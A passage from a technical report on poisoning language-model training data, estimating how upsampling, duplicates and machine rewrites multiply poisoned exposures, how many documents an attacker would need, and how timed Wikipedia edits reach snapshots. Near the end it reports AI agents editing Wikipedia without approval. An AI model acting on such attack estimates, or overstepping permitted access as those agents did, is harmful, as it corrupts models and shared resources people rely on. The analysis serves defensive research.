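*FineWeb2* (2025), a web collection in more than 1,000 languages, also repeats documents according to their number of copies. K2-V2's builders had introduced the 3, 5, 8 and 10 scheme in an earlier dataset. *FineWeb2* criticises that scheme for favouring the most-copied pages, which the paper found to be generally worse.

They set their own weights by measuring what share of documents their quality filters removed at each number of copies. The copy count with the lowest removal rate got a weight of 10, counts with removal rates above the overall average got a weight of 1, and the rest fell in between. In French and most other languages they checked, the filters removed more than average from both pages with no copies and the most-copied pages, so the highest weights went to pages with a moderate number of copies.

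When the FineWeb2 team trained models in nine languages, this repetition generally improved them. It also means an attacker gains nothing by copying a page an extreme number of times, but a poisoned page with a moderate number of copies could still get a weight of 10. The weight depends on how good other pages with the same number of copies tend to be, so the page's own content matters only if a filter removes it. The team publishes the number of copies with each document and lets users decide whether to repeat any.

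*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese pages, offers optional weights that rise with the number of copies of a page. Its builders cap the weights for very large groups of copies, which they regard as a sign of spam or boilerplate.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes almost the opposite approach late in training. It grouped Chinese and English web pages by meaning into more than 100,000 clusters and used fewer pages from clusters that were too large. This could reduce a large number of similar poisoned pages, even if their wording differed enough for ordinary deduplication to miss them.

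### Repetition that nobody chose

A builder can also repeat web pages without setting any weights, by leaving some duplicates in the data. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a 15-trillion-token collection of mostly English pages from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Its builders removed duplicates within each snapshot but not between snapshots. A page that stayed online unchanged could therefore appear up to 96 times, and a model would train on every copy in a single pass over the collection.

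Dataset builders had a reason to keep some duplicates. The FineWeb2 team explains that removing more than the largest groups of duplicates can harm a model, because it gives more weight to pages that are unique only because they are junk. But when duplicates remain, the repetition factor for the whole collection is a poor guide to how often the model sees any one page. For example, OPEN-1B's builders used a filtered version of FineWeb, so the model could have seen a long-lived page many times even though its overall factor was 0.89.

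In small languages, the crawl and the curated sources can contain much of the same text. In 70% of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in FineWeb2, more than half the documents come from sites related to Wikipedia or the Bible. A developer who adds a separate Wikipedia dataset for such a language may therefore repeat many articles.

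## Does a repeated poisoned document count as much as a new one?

A model trained with Olmo 3's cap on repetition can see the same web page seven times, but this may teach it less than seeing seven different texts. No published experiment appears to have measured the difference for poison. The best-known backdoor study used documents that were all different, and the most careful work on repetition concerns how models memorise ordinary text. Together they suggest that extra copies add to the effect of poison, though each copy probably adds less than a new document would. If a source has a repetition factor of six, an attacker might need from 42 to 250 documents to match the successful attack by Souly and colleagues.

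### What the 250-document experiment tested

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch. They used four model sizes, each trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and training length, they tested all three numbers of poisoned documents, with three random seeds each.

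To check whether the attack had worked, the team compared the text each model produced with and without the trigger. They measured perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. They tested no numbers in between, so the threshold could be anywhere from just over 100 to 250.

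Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, the trigger and a newly drawn stretch of random tokens, so no two were the same. The models also seem to have trained on each document only once, although the team explicitly states that it did not repeat data only for some later fine-tuning experiments. The result therefore concerns 250 exposures to 250 different texts.

The number 250 also comes from a test of one simple behaviour at the end of pretraining, and a harder attack can need far more. Hu and colleagues put 2,500 poisoned documents into the training data of their 4-billion-parameter model. They gave the finished agent 32 attempts at each prompt containing a rare-string trigger, and it produced the attacker's command at least once on only 1.4% of those prompts. With 200 times as many poisoned documents, the figure was 20%. Each percentage comes from a single training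 run, but the gap between them is large.

### Number of documents or share of the data?

Souly and colleagues concluded that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. Their 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, a 22-fold difference, yet the attack worked about equally well. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after a similar number of poisoned documents, even though the larger ones had by then trained on much more clean text.

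The team found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even when their share varied from 0.1% to 5%. In fine-tuning experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

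Other studies have fixed the poisoned share of the data instead. Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues trained models of every size on about 100 billion tokens, so a given share always meant the same amount of poison. Their results cannot show whether the share or the amount mattered, but they are compatible with an attack needing a fixed amount. The gibberish attack of Zhang and colleagues clearly survived post-training when poison made up 0.001% of the data (a million tokens), but did not clearly survive at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). The 250 documents of Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000 tokens, which falls between the two.

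Upsampling raises both the count and the share of poisoned documents in training. Suppose a source that the builder uses six times contains 42 poisoned documents of the same average length. Training then includes 252 exposures to poisoned documents, totalling about 423,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of a 260-billion-token run. By either measure, this is almost exactly the dose that worked with 250 separate documents.

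If copies count in full, six passes cut the number of documents an attacker needs by a factor of six under both theories. The theories disagree about how many exposures an attacker needs in a long run. Soofi S trained on about 27 trillion tokens, roughly 100 times as many as the largest model in the 250-document experiment. If the count matters, 250 exposures would still be enough, but if the share matters, the attacker would need about 26,000 exposures to reach 0.00016% of the data, or 4,300 documents with six passes each. Nobody has tested whether the constant count holds in a run of that length.

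The share does seem to be the right measure for an attacker who only wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training data without any trigger and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*

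Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, and *C* and *a* depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. If upsampling multiplies the poisoned share by *r*, and each copy does as much harm as a new document, the damage grows by a factor of *r*^*a*. Under simple mathematical assumptions *a* would be 2, so six passes would do 36 times as much damage as one. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and most of the paper is about why. But these experiments used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do, and an outsider would struggle to supply that much.

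### Poison that was probably repeated

The company-preference experiments of Graf and colleagues come closest to testing repeated poison. In each experiment, they filled a fixed share of the training tokens with only 40 short question-and-answer pairs, so they must have repeated the pairs many times.

The paper does not give the number of repeats, but we can estimate it. The poisoned question-and-answer pairs averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so a set of 40 had about 2,000 tokens. The smallest model trained on about 2.6 billion tokens. At the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%, its training data included 26,000 tokens of poison, or 13 copies of each pair. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so at the highest rate, 0.1%, each pair would have appeared about 26,000 times.

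The table lists their results for three model sizes, ordered by the estimated number of copies. The last column shows how much more often the poisoned model favoured the attacker's company than a clean model did, before post-training.

| Copies of each pair (estimate) | Model size | Share of data poisoned | Increase in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 points |
| 52 | 260 million | 0.001% | 6.5 |
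| 130 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 260 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 520 | 260 million | 0.01% | 15.1 |
| 1,300 | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2,600 | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 |
| 5,200 | 260 million | 0.1% | 19.6 |
| 26,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 |

Extra copies had a clear effect up to about 1,000 of each pair, after which the effect levelled off. Going from 2,600 copies to 26,000 changed the largest model's result by only 0.3 points. The team tested the models on 20 pairs kept out of training, so the models had learned a general preference as well as any fixed wording.

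The number of copies also predicts the effect better than the share does. The smallest model at a 0.01% share and the largest at a 0.001% share changed by similar amounts. The study's other two models, with 150 million and 709 million parameters, roughly fit the same pattern. But larger models may learn more from each copy, and this comparison cannot separate that effect from the effect of the number of copies.

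This is good evidence that models learn something from repeated poison. We can't tell from it how much a copy counts compared with a new document, because the team did not train a model on the same amount of poison from different pairs. The evidence also concerns belief manipulation specifically. In the largest model, the effect left after post-training was small, between two and four points at all three poisoning rates, so a hundred times as many copies made no clear difference to the finished model.

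Zhang and colleagues must also have repeated their belief poison. They filled 100 million tokens with 4,000 short exchanges, based on 40 training questions for each of 100 comparisons. That averages 25,000 tokens per exchange, but each exchange is only a sentence or two long, so each must have appeared hundreds of times, identical except for changes of format.

### How models memorise repeated text

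Experiments on memorisation have varied the number of copies much more carefully. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) added book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts to ordinary training data. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

More copies led to more memorisation, and even a single copy raised the models' accuracy on some of the test questions. After 16 copies of a biography, the larger model trained on the smaller dataset could fill in a missing detail almost perfectly when given the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the person's name.

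The number of copies needed also depended on how the team measured memorisation. After four copies of a Wikipedia passage, that model predicted the passage better than text it had not been trained on. A stricter test of whether it could reproduce the passage showed no difference until 16 copies. A backdoor might likewise leave traces in a model well before it works reliably.

Wei and colleagues also found that dilution weakens memorisation. Models trained on 500 billion tokens remembered text less strongly than models trained on 100 billion tokens that saw the same number of copies. This seems to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that a backdoor takes a roughly constant number of poisoned documents, however large the dataset. One possible reason is that Souly and colleagues mostly increased model size along with the data, and larger models memorise from fewer copies. That cannot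 be the whole explanation, because their two smaller model sizes showed little dilution even when only the amount of data varied, by a factor of four.

A difference between the two tasks could also explain the results, though nobody seems to have tested this. A backdoor trigger may appear nowhere in the clean data, so clean training does little to change what the model has learned about it. A passage from a book resembles a great deal of other text, and training on that text can interfere with what the model has learned about the passage.

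Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive text by training on more data. This works only if the added text is new, because training longer on the same sources repeats the sensitive text along with everything else, so its share of the training data stays the same.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, found diminishing returns from repetition in a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens. When they put test questions into the training data four times, the model gained an unfair advantage of about one percentage point on those questions. With 144 copies the advantage was 19 points, so 36 times as many copies had about 19 times the effect.

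In another of the ten experiments, they inserted sequences of rare tokens and measured how well the model's behaviour revealed that it had trained on them. Sixteen copies only doubled this privacy risk compared with one copy. If the risk were proportional to the effective dose, each extra copy would add, on average, only a fifteenth as much as the first. But a risk score need not double when the dose does, even if every text is new, so the figure would be a poor guide to poisoning.

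The same training run also contained backdoors copied from Zhang and colleagues, and one designed to make the model reveal its prompt worked. Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore tested both backdoors and repetition in one model, but they varied the number of copies only for the texts they wanted it to memorise.

### Exact copies and paraphrases

Upsampling shows the model exact copies, whereas 250 separate documents express the same idea in different words. Studies of factual learning give some sense of the difference. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that exact repeats helped models up to about 20 exposures, after which performance levelled off and then fell sharply, while paraphrases kept helping up to about 40. Most documented repetition factors are well below 20, so a typical upsampled source would not be repeated often enough for exact copies to hurt performance.

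Paraphrases had an advantage over exact copies only in models with at least 7 billion parameters, and paraphrasing slightly harmed a model with 1 billion. The advantage also shrank with larger batch sizes (the number of texts a model processes before each update), and with large batches, exact copies did nearly as well. Large pretraining runs usually use large batches, which suggests that a repeated poisoned document counts only slightly less than a new one.

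In tests of individual facts, however, models trained on exact copies gained almost nothing from larger batches. The paper's explanation is that a model that has memorised a sentence word for word cannot easily use it to answer a question that is worded differently.

Wei and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced exact copies of biographies with paraphrases. When the number of copies was high, this made their larger model better at recalling details from a person's name alone. But paraphrasing did not always help. A model trained on reworded exam questions failed to answer the originals.

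The best argument for discounting copies is that a backdoor has to work in contexts that were not in the model's training data, so it may depend on this more flexible kind of learning. When a model trains on the same poisoned document for the sixth time, it can improve its predictions just by memorising the text, without learning the rule behind it. A new document puts more pressure on the model to learn the rule.

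The one-epoch experiments by Hu and colleagues fit this argument but do not prove it. The researchers varied the topic and style of their poisoned documents so that the behaviour would carry over to new situations, and it did. After the first stage of post-training, their largest model responded to trigger file paths that were missing from the poisoned documents about as often as to those it had seen (92.0% and 92.2% of prompts). They did not train a comparison model on a few documents repeated many times, so we don't know how much the variety contributed.

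### When the copies appear

A model can forget what it has learned if it does not see it again. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that the loss of new facts follows a power law in the number of training steps, so models forget quickly at first and then more slowly. With smaller batches, forgetting was faster and facts had to recur more often to stay learned.

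Wei and colleagues tested timing by adding their texts during only part of a training run. The final model had not memorised texts that appeared only in the first quarter, but it had memorised texts that appeared only in the last quarter more than texts spread over the whole run. Backdoors also fade, though perhaps more slowly. When Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching models on clean text, the attack's success rate declined gradually.

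Upsampling counteracts forgetting because the model trains on the same documents repeatedly. Training on 42 documents six times each would reinforce their shared behaviour about as often as training on 250 documents once each, as long as the builder spreads the exposures evenly through training.

Spacing the copies evenly may also help an attack. Souly and colleagues found that when many poisoned examples were in the same batch, the model needed to see more of them to learn the behaviour. They suggest that the model has to be updated on poisoned examples a certain number of separate times. Copies of one document in a well-shuffled run would rarely share a batch, so each would usually contribute to a separate update.

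Many builders use more curated text towards the end of training, which could make poison in that text more or less effective. The model has less time to forget late text, but builders usually also lower the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes with each batch. In fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, poison that came only at the end had little effect if the learning rate had fallen close to zero. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown whether poison persists differently in late phases that favour high-quality data.

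### How many documents would be enough?

The effective-dose formula can be turned around to show how many documents an attacker needs. With *v* again standing for the value of an extra copy compared with a new document, reaching a threshold *D* takes at least

*n* = *D* / (1 + *v*(*r* − 1))

documents in the training data. The table uses a threshold of 250 and rounds up. The last row is close to the factor for Wikipedia and its sister sites in the longer Comma run.

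| Repetition factor | Copies count in full (*v* = 1) | Extra copies count half (*v* = 0.5) | Extra copies count for nothing (*v* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 2 | 125 | 167 | 250 |
| 4 | 63 | 100 | 250 |
| 6 | 42 | 72 | 250 |
| 13 | 20 | 36 | 250 |

With a repetition factor of six, an attacker needs 42 poisoned documents if copies count in full, 72 if each extra copy counts half, and 250 if extra copies have no effect. The real threshold could be just above 100, which would lower these numbers to 17, 29 and 101. The numbers may also be far too low for a more complicated attack, or for one that has to survive post-training.

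A constant *v* is a simplification, because later copies probably teach less than earlier ones. If each exposure is worth a fraction *q* of the one before, a document that the model sees *r* times is worth

1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*^(*r* − 1) = (1 − *q*^*r*) / (1 − *q*)

new documents. When *q* is 0.9, six exposures are worth about 4.7 documents and the attacker needs 54. When *q* is 0.5, they are worth just under two, and the attacker needs 127. In the second case even endless repetition could not make one document worth more than two, so raising a source's repetition factor from 6 to 13 would add almost nothing to the risk.

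The evidence makes *v* = 0 unlikely. Graf and colleagues found that repeated texts changed their models' preferences, and every memorisation study found some effect of repetition. A second exposure could plausibly count in full, since Chai and Xiong found that a second pass over ordinary text was worth nearly as much as new text. A sixth exposure probably counts for less. For a factor of six, a figure between 42 and 100 documents is therefore a reasonable guess.

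Small differences in *v* could matter a lot if learning has a sharp threshold. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports abrupt changes in how much models learn from a source as its share of the mixture rises, with a threshold that depends on model size. That work is about facts, but the failure with 100 documents and success with 250 suggest that backdoors may behave similarly. For example, 60 poisoned documents in a source with a factor of six would give an effective dose of 360 if copies count in full, well above 250, but only 210 if extra copies count half. Whether the attack succeeds could therefore depend on the value of *v*, which nobody has measured.

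### The missing experiment

None of these studies poisoned a source and then upsampled it. Souly and colleagues used distinct poisoned documents, and Hu and colleagues trained for one epoch. Graf and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues repeated some of their poison, but they did not compare the repeats with an equal amount of new text.

Researchers could test this fairly simply by training one model on 250 different poisoned documents and another on 42 of them, each repeated six times, with everything else the same. Since 100 different documents were not enough in the original experiment, success with 42 would have to come from repetition. The smallest models in that experiment had 600 million parameters, which takes little compute to train by current standards. Trying other combinations of documents and repeats would then show how quickly additional copies become less effective.

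Developers of large models could also measure the effect of repetition in their own training runs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers deliberately add harmless backdoors at different rates to learn when attacks work and last. If developers put some of these backdoors in sources they repeat and others in sources they use once, they would learn how much a repeated copy counts compared with a new document at full scale.

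## Do machine-rewritten copies multiply the dose further?

Machine-rewritten copies can multiply the dose further, especially when the poison is a biased or false claim in fluent prose. Builders now often have a language model rephrase good documents or turn them into questions and answers. One poisoned page can then yield several training texts, which builders may also repeat. In the main test of this effect, rewriting removed nearly all gibberish and most triggers but kept about two thirds of biased claims. Builders usually train on the original page as well, so rewriting rarely removes all the poison.

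### How many versions builders make

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) call synthetic data (text written by a model) a standard component of training. They turned web pages into maths problems, lists of common questions, tables and tutorials, producing 1.35 billion samples with 486 billion tokens. Their rewriting model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and a larger one brought no benefit for most kinds of rewriting, so the method takes little enough compute to use on a large part of the web.

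For *Nemotron-CC*, Nvidia used a 12-billion-parameter model to rewrite pages from the top quality tier in five ways: a paraphrase in the style of Wikipedia, a set of questions and answers, a condensed version, a passage of extracted knowledge and a list of facts. The model produced about 1.54 trillion tokens of rewrites from 451 billion tokens of original text. Low-quality pages got a single Wikipedia-style rewrite to clean them up, and the middle tiers got none. Nvidia used the same five kinds of rewrite to train the family of models described in *Nemotron-H* (2025). For *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2*, it also translated the English questions and answers into fifteen languages, so a claim from one English page could reach the model in sixteen.

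Other builders make fewer or more versions of each text. *Kimi K2* (2025), which describes a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports that the team rephrased each large body of knowledge text at most twice. The Soofi S training data includes five kinds of text generated from code in public repositories, such as reviews, rewritten versions and translations into other programming languages. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) describes research runs that used up to 16 paraphrases per document. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes runs that cycled through the rewrites until training ended.

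The most extreme case is SYNTH, a public dataset whose German part was used to train Soofi S. According to Droste and colleagues, its makers generated 79.6 million samples from 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles, or about 1,360 per article. A false sentence in one article would affect only the samples that drew on it, but there could still be many of them.

### Rewrites don't raise the repetition factor

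A dataset builder who adds rewrites to a training pool counts them as new text. If the pool contains five rewrites of a page and the model trains on the whole pool twice, the published repetition factor is 2, but the model has seen versions of that page ten times. A cap on repetition doesn't limit these extra exposures, and deduplication that looks for shared word sequences will probably miss most of the rewrites.

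Rewriting can also bring back pages that a quality filter would have thrown away. Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality training set with rewritten low-quality pages, and the model's average test score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. This gives builders a reason to use low-quality pages, which would make any poison in them more likely to enter the training data.

### What survives rewriting

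Graf and colleagues tested four kinds of poison from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, planting each kind in more than 250 web pages that had already passed their quality filters. They split the pages into paragraphs of at most 225 words and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph separately in the style of Wikipedia. They then rejoined the paragraphs and checked whether the poison was still there, using either text matching or a larger model's judgment.

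| Poison | Pages | What they looked for | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeating the user's instructions after a trigger | 310 | The repeated text | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | 300 | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | 300 | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| Favouring one company or product over another | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |

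The pattern makes sense because builders use rewriting to improve a text's form while keeping its meaning. A claim that one aircraft maker is better than another has a meaning to keep, while gibberish has none. For *Nemotron-CC*, Nvidia instructed the model to preserve factual information and details such as numbers. The Kimi K2 team compared each rewrite with its source to catch distortions, but a faithful paraphrase of a false claim would pass that check.

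The harmful answers are unusual because most lost their trigger but kept their content. A model can't learn a backdoor from texts without the trigger, but training on these texts might make it more willing to give harmful answers in general. Graf and colleagues did not train models on the rewritten pages, so we don't know how large that effect would be.

The 65.3% figure is based on 300 pages, so its margin of error is about five points. A bigger uncertainty is that the team used only one rewriting model and one style. A condensed version or a list of facts could easily leave out a reader's comment that a paraphrase would keep. The main trigger was a meaningless string of letters, and the others the team tried survived no better. It is also unclear how well a trigger would survive if it resembled ordinary text, like the file paths in the experiments by Hu and colleagues.

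Rewriting can also change a claim's format, which may affect whether its influence survives post-training. When Graf and colleagues trained their largest model on biased claims formatted as labelled questions and answers, a shift of 2.2 percentage points remained after post-training. The shift disappeared when the labels were removed. A developer who rewrites pages as labelled questions and answers could therefore make a biased claim more durable, though a difference of about two points may be noise.

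### A worked example

Suppose a builder makes *k* rewrites of a poisoned page and a share *s* of them keep the poison. If the model makes *r*₀ passes over the original and *r*₁ over each rewrite, the expected number of exposures is

*E* = *r*₀ + *k* · *s* · *r*₁

In the first training phase of Soofi S, the builders scheduled three passes over a set of high-quality pages from *Nemotron-CC* and two over question-and-answer versions of those pages. Nvidia had made those versions by adding questions and answers to the end of the original text, so the model would train on the original wording five times rather than three.

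Now assume that each of the other four kinds of rewrite also gets two passes, which is the low end of the range for synthetic text in Soofi S. The total becomes

*E* = 3 + 2 + (4 × *s* × 2) = 5 + 8*s*

For a biased claim, *s* is 0.653 and the model gets about 10.2 exposures per page. For gibberish, *s* is 0.012 and the model gets about 5.1. Since the first phase used only 87% of the text prepared for it, the actual numbers would be closer to 8.9 and 4.4, not counting the second phase.

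So 100 pages with a biased claim would produce about 1,020 scheduled exposures, compared with 300 from the original pages alone. That estimate is probably high, because the condensed versions in *Nemotron-CC* were only about a third as long as their sources and must have left a lot out. Rewrites also tend to be shorter than their originals, averaging 708 tokens against 1,243 in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, so the poison's share of the tokens would grow less than the number of exposures.

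Rewritten copies increase exposure a little even for gibberish. If each copy counts as a full exposure, an attacker would need about 50 poisoned pages to reach 250 exposures, compared with 84 if the builder had used only the originals. Almost all of that reduction comes from the question-and-answer versions, which include the original text.

Thirteen passes over exact copies of a page would expose the model to the claim 13 times, compared with 10.2 times when the passes are split between the original (three) and five rewrites (two each). Rewriting is therefore slightly safer than the same amount of plain repetition. But builders rarely repeat a web page 13 times, and rewriting lets them use it that often with less harm to the model.

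### Are reworded copies more effective?

Varied wordings may teach a model more than exact copies do. The *Kimi K2* team compared the two using an early version of its model, text from Wikipedia and a test of short factual questions. The model saw the material ten times in each case:

| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original text, ten passes | 23.8% |
| One rewrite, ten passes | 27.4% |
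| Ten different rewrites, one pass each | 28.9% |

Ten rewrites beat ten copies of the original by about five points. Most of that gain came from using a single rewrite, so restating the facts at all seems to have helped more than restating them in many ways. The team reports one result for each method. It tested genuine facts, but a model would probably learn a false claim written in the same kind of prose in much the same way.

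Builders also have reason to want varied rewrites. Niklaus and colleagues found that a rewriting model with varied output produced better training data than one that stuck rigidly to a format. In a sample of 10,000 outputs from the more rigid model, 7,619 began with the same word. A builder who avoids this uniformity will also produce more varied versions of any poisoned claim that survives rewriting.

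Rewriting may therefore strengthen belief manipulation both by adding exposures and by making each one more effective. It does much less to strengthen a backdoor that depends on an odd string of characters, because the new versions rarely keep the string.

### When the model writing the data is poisoned

The poison could also be in the model that generates the synthetic data, not just in the source text. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) poisoned one model, had it answer a large set of ordinary questions, and trained a second model on the answers.

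With existing attacks, fewer than 0.1% of the answers contained any poison, because the first model misbehaves only on a narrow range of topics or triggers that ordinary questions seldom touch. The team checked more than 4.3 million questions from public datasets, and at most 0.24% of those in any one dataset were related to the poisoned topics they examined. They argue that poisoning the first model more heavily would not help the attacker, who would still have no control over the questions.

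They also showed that an attacker can make poison spread much further by designing it to appear in answers to unrelated questions. The attack then worked about as well on the second model as on the first, so the ordinary result is reassuring only for attacks not designed to spread.

A low percentage is also less reassuring in a very large dataset if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. At one in a million, a dataset of 1.35 billion samples would still contain 1,350 poisoned ones. However, Liang and colleagues studied answers to questions for fine-tuning, and a model rewriting a given page has less freedom to add something new, so the rate for rewriting could be quite different.

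### Rewriting as a defence

Since rewriting removes some poisons, a builder could use it as a defence. Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested this in *Be Kind, Rewrite* against five backdoor attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger appears. They rewrote the poisoned training examples, then fine-tuned four models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on the rewritten versions.

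Without any defence, the attacks worked 74.6% of the time on average. Three methods that only asked a model to rewrite the examples cut this to 40–43%. The best method also showed the rewriting model some similar but harmless examples, and cut the rate to 30.7%. In a timing test on one attack and one model, the best method made the whole process 38.5% longer, while a rival defence that filters the finished model's output took about seven times as long as no defence.

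This result may not carry over to pretraining. Halloran and Bhatt used small sets of instructions and answers, told the rewriting model to make the text safe, and threw away the original examples. People who build pretraining datasets mostly rewrite text to improve its quality and add the new versions to the old ones, which leaves the original poison in place. The attacks also used openly harmful content, and a model told to make text safe is less likely to change a sentence that praises one car maker over another.

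In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, models trained only on rewritten text did worse than models trained on a mixture of rewritten and original text. When the text was rewritten as tutorials, the average score was 12.3 without the originals and 14.3 with them, but for maths problems the difference was only 0.1.

A builder could partly avoid that drawback by keeping only the rewrites of less trusted pages and taking original text from sources it trusts more. If the survival rates measured by Graf and colleagues held, this would remove about 99% of gibberish poison and 93% of the triggers for harmful answers, but only about a third of the biased claims. The remaining biased claims would reach the model in clean, varied prose.

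## How open is Wikipedia to poisoning?

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, so an outsider can easily add text. Keeping it there is harder, because volunteers undo most of the edits they object to within a day. A bad edit can still reach a model if it is live when somebody copies the site for training, or if it looks plausible enough that nobody removes it. Several groups have tried to influence Wikipedia's content, and some of their edits have lasted, but the evidence that such edits have changed a model is much weaker.

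### Why a deleted edit can still reach a model

Wikipedia asks people who want the whole encyclopedia to download a copy instead of crawling the live site. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, makes these copies, called snapshots or dumps, on a regular schedule. It made two a month for English Wikipedia when Carlini and colleagues studied it.

If a bad edit is live when Wikimedia copies an article into a snapshot, it stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer soon undoes it. The next snapshot will contain the repaired article, but a dataset made from the earlier snapshot keeps the bad edit until somebody rebuilds the dataset.

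### How much of Wikipedia could an attacker alter?

Carlini and colleagues thought it would be unethical to vandalise Wikipedia to test how open it is to poisoning, so they studied past edits instead. They collected every edit from January 2021 to June 2022, searched for phrases that editors often use when they undo a change, and measured how long each undone edit had stayed up. On English Wikipedia, about half were gone within five minutes and 90% within a day, but roughly a third lasted more than an hour.

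Carlini and colleagues compared these times with records of when the snapshots had captured each article, and estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. They made cautious assumptions and allowed only one attempt per article, so a single edit could have a higher chance of success. However, they did not model Wikipedia's limits on how fast people can edit or its bans on abusive users, which they expected to stop anyone from altering so many articles. The reversion times also include honest mistakes and disagreements, which editors may handle more slowly or more quickly than an attack.

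The 6.5% is more useful as a rough estimate of the chance that any one of a few malicious edits gets into a snapshot than as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison. At that rate, an attacker would have to alter about 3,800 articles to get 250 into one snapshot. If the builder repeated Wikipedia six times and each copy counted as much as a separate article, 42 poisoned articles would have the same effect, but getting them in would still take about 650 attempts. Hundreds of similar edits around the same time would probably attract attention, making later ones less likely to succeed.

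The Wikipedia figure is 50 times the 0.13% that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments on web pages. The two are not strictly comparable, because the estimate for comments accounts for text that the crawler misses or the dataset builder filters out, while the Wikipedia estimate only covers what gets into the snapshot.

Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 other languages. The share of articles that an attacker could have altered ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 editions were easier to poison than the English one. The difference came mainly from how Wikimedia makes snapshots of smaller editions, and the team did not find that their volunteers were slower. The method produces very low estimates for some small editions, such as Slovak and Slovenian, because they have few edits to measure, so a low figure doesn't prove that an edition is safe.

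Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the study came out. Carlini and colleagues suggested ways to make the snapshots safer, but it is unclear whether the foundation has adopted any of them.

These estimates only cover edits that somebody eventually undid. A poisoned edit that nobody undoes will be in every later snapshot, so the attacker doesn't need to time it. How often poisoned edits can survive this way depends on the volunteers who check changes.

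### How volunteers handle AI text and organised editing

Language models have made it much easier to write large numbers of plausible edits, and several Wikipedia communities have responded by restricting use of the models. English Wikipedia now bans AI-generated articles. In IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026), a volunteer discusses the ban, changing methods for detecting machine-written text, and unreliable citations.

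The Ukrainian edition adopted a similar rule in May, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026). Its editors may not use a language model to write or rewrite an article, but they may use one to proofread their own text, or to translate if they know both languages and check the result carefully.

These rules seem to be aimed mainly at error, not sabotage. *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Jimmy Wales gave AI's tendency to invent facts as a reason for not letting it edit articles directly. The rules should still make a large campaign of machine-written edits harder, as long as volunteers can recognise the text, but they don't address misleading sentences written by hand.

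Wikipedia requires editors to disclose their bots and get community approval for them, but some operators ignore these rules. Gizmodo describes an AI agent that volunteers blocked, whose owner called the ban an overreaction. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation reported a larger case, in which agents that it attributes to OpenAI had edited its sites without approval.

Nothing suggests that the agents in that case were trying to influence a model's training data. The Moscow Times' *ИИ-агенты от OpenAI стали атаковать сервисы Википедии и править тексты статей* (2026) reports that nearly all the edits were tests in sandboxes, which are practice areas separate from the articles. The foundation called some edits potentially malicious, but Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, explains that these were attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other websites.

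Volunteers also act against people who organise others to edit. In 2026 they banned Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger after he tried to recruit his followers to help change its rules on how articles represent different viewpoints. Sanger did this in public, but a group that coordinates in private and follows the rules on each edit is much harder to spot.

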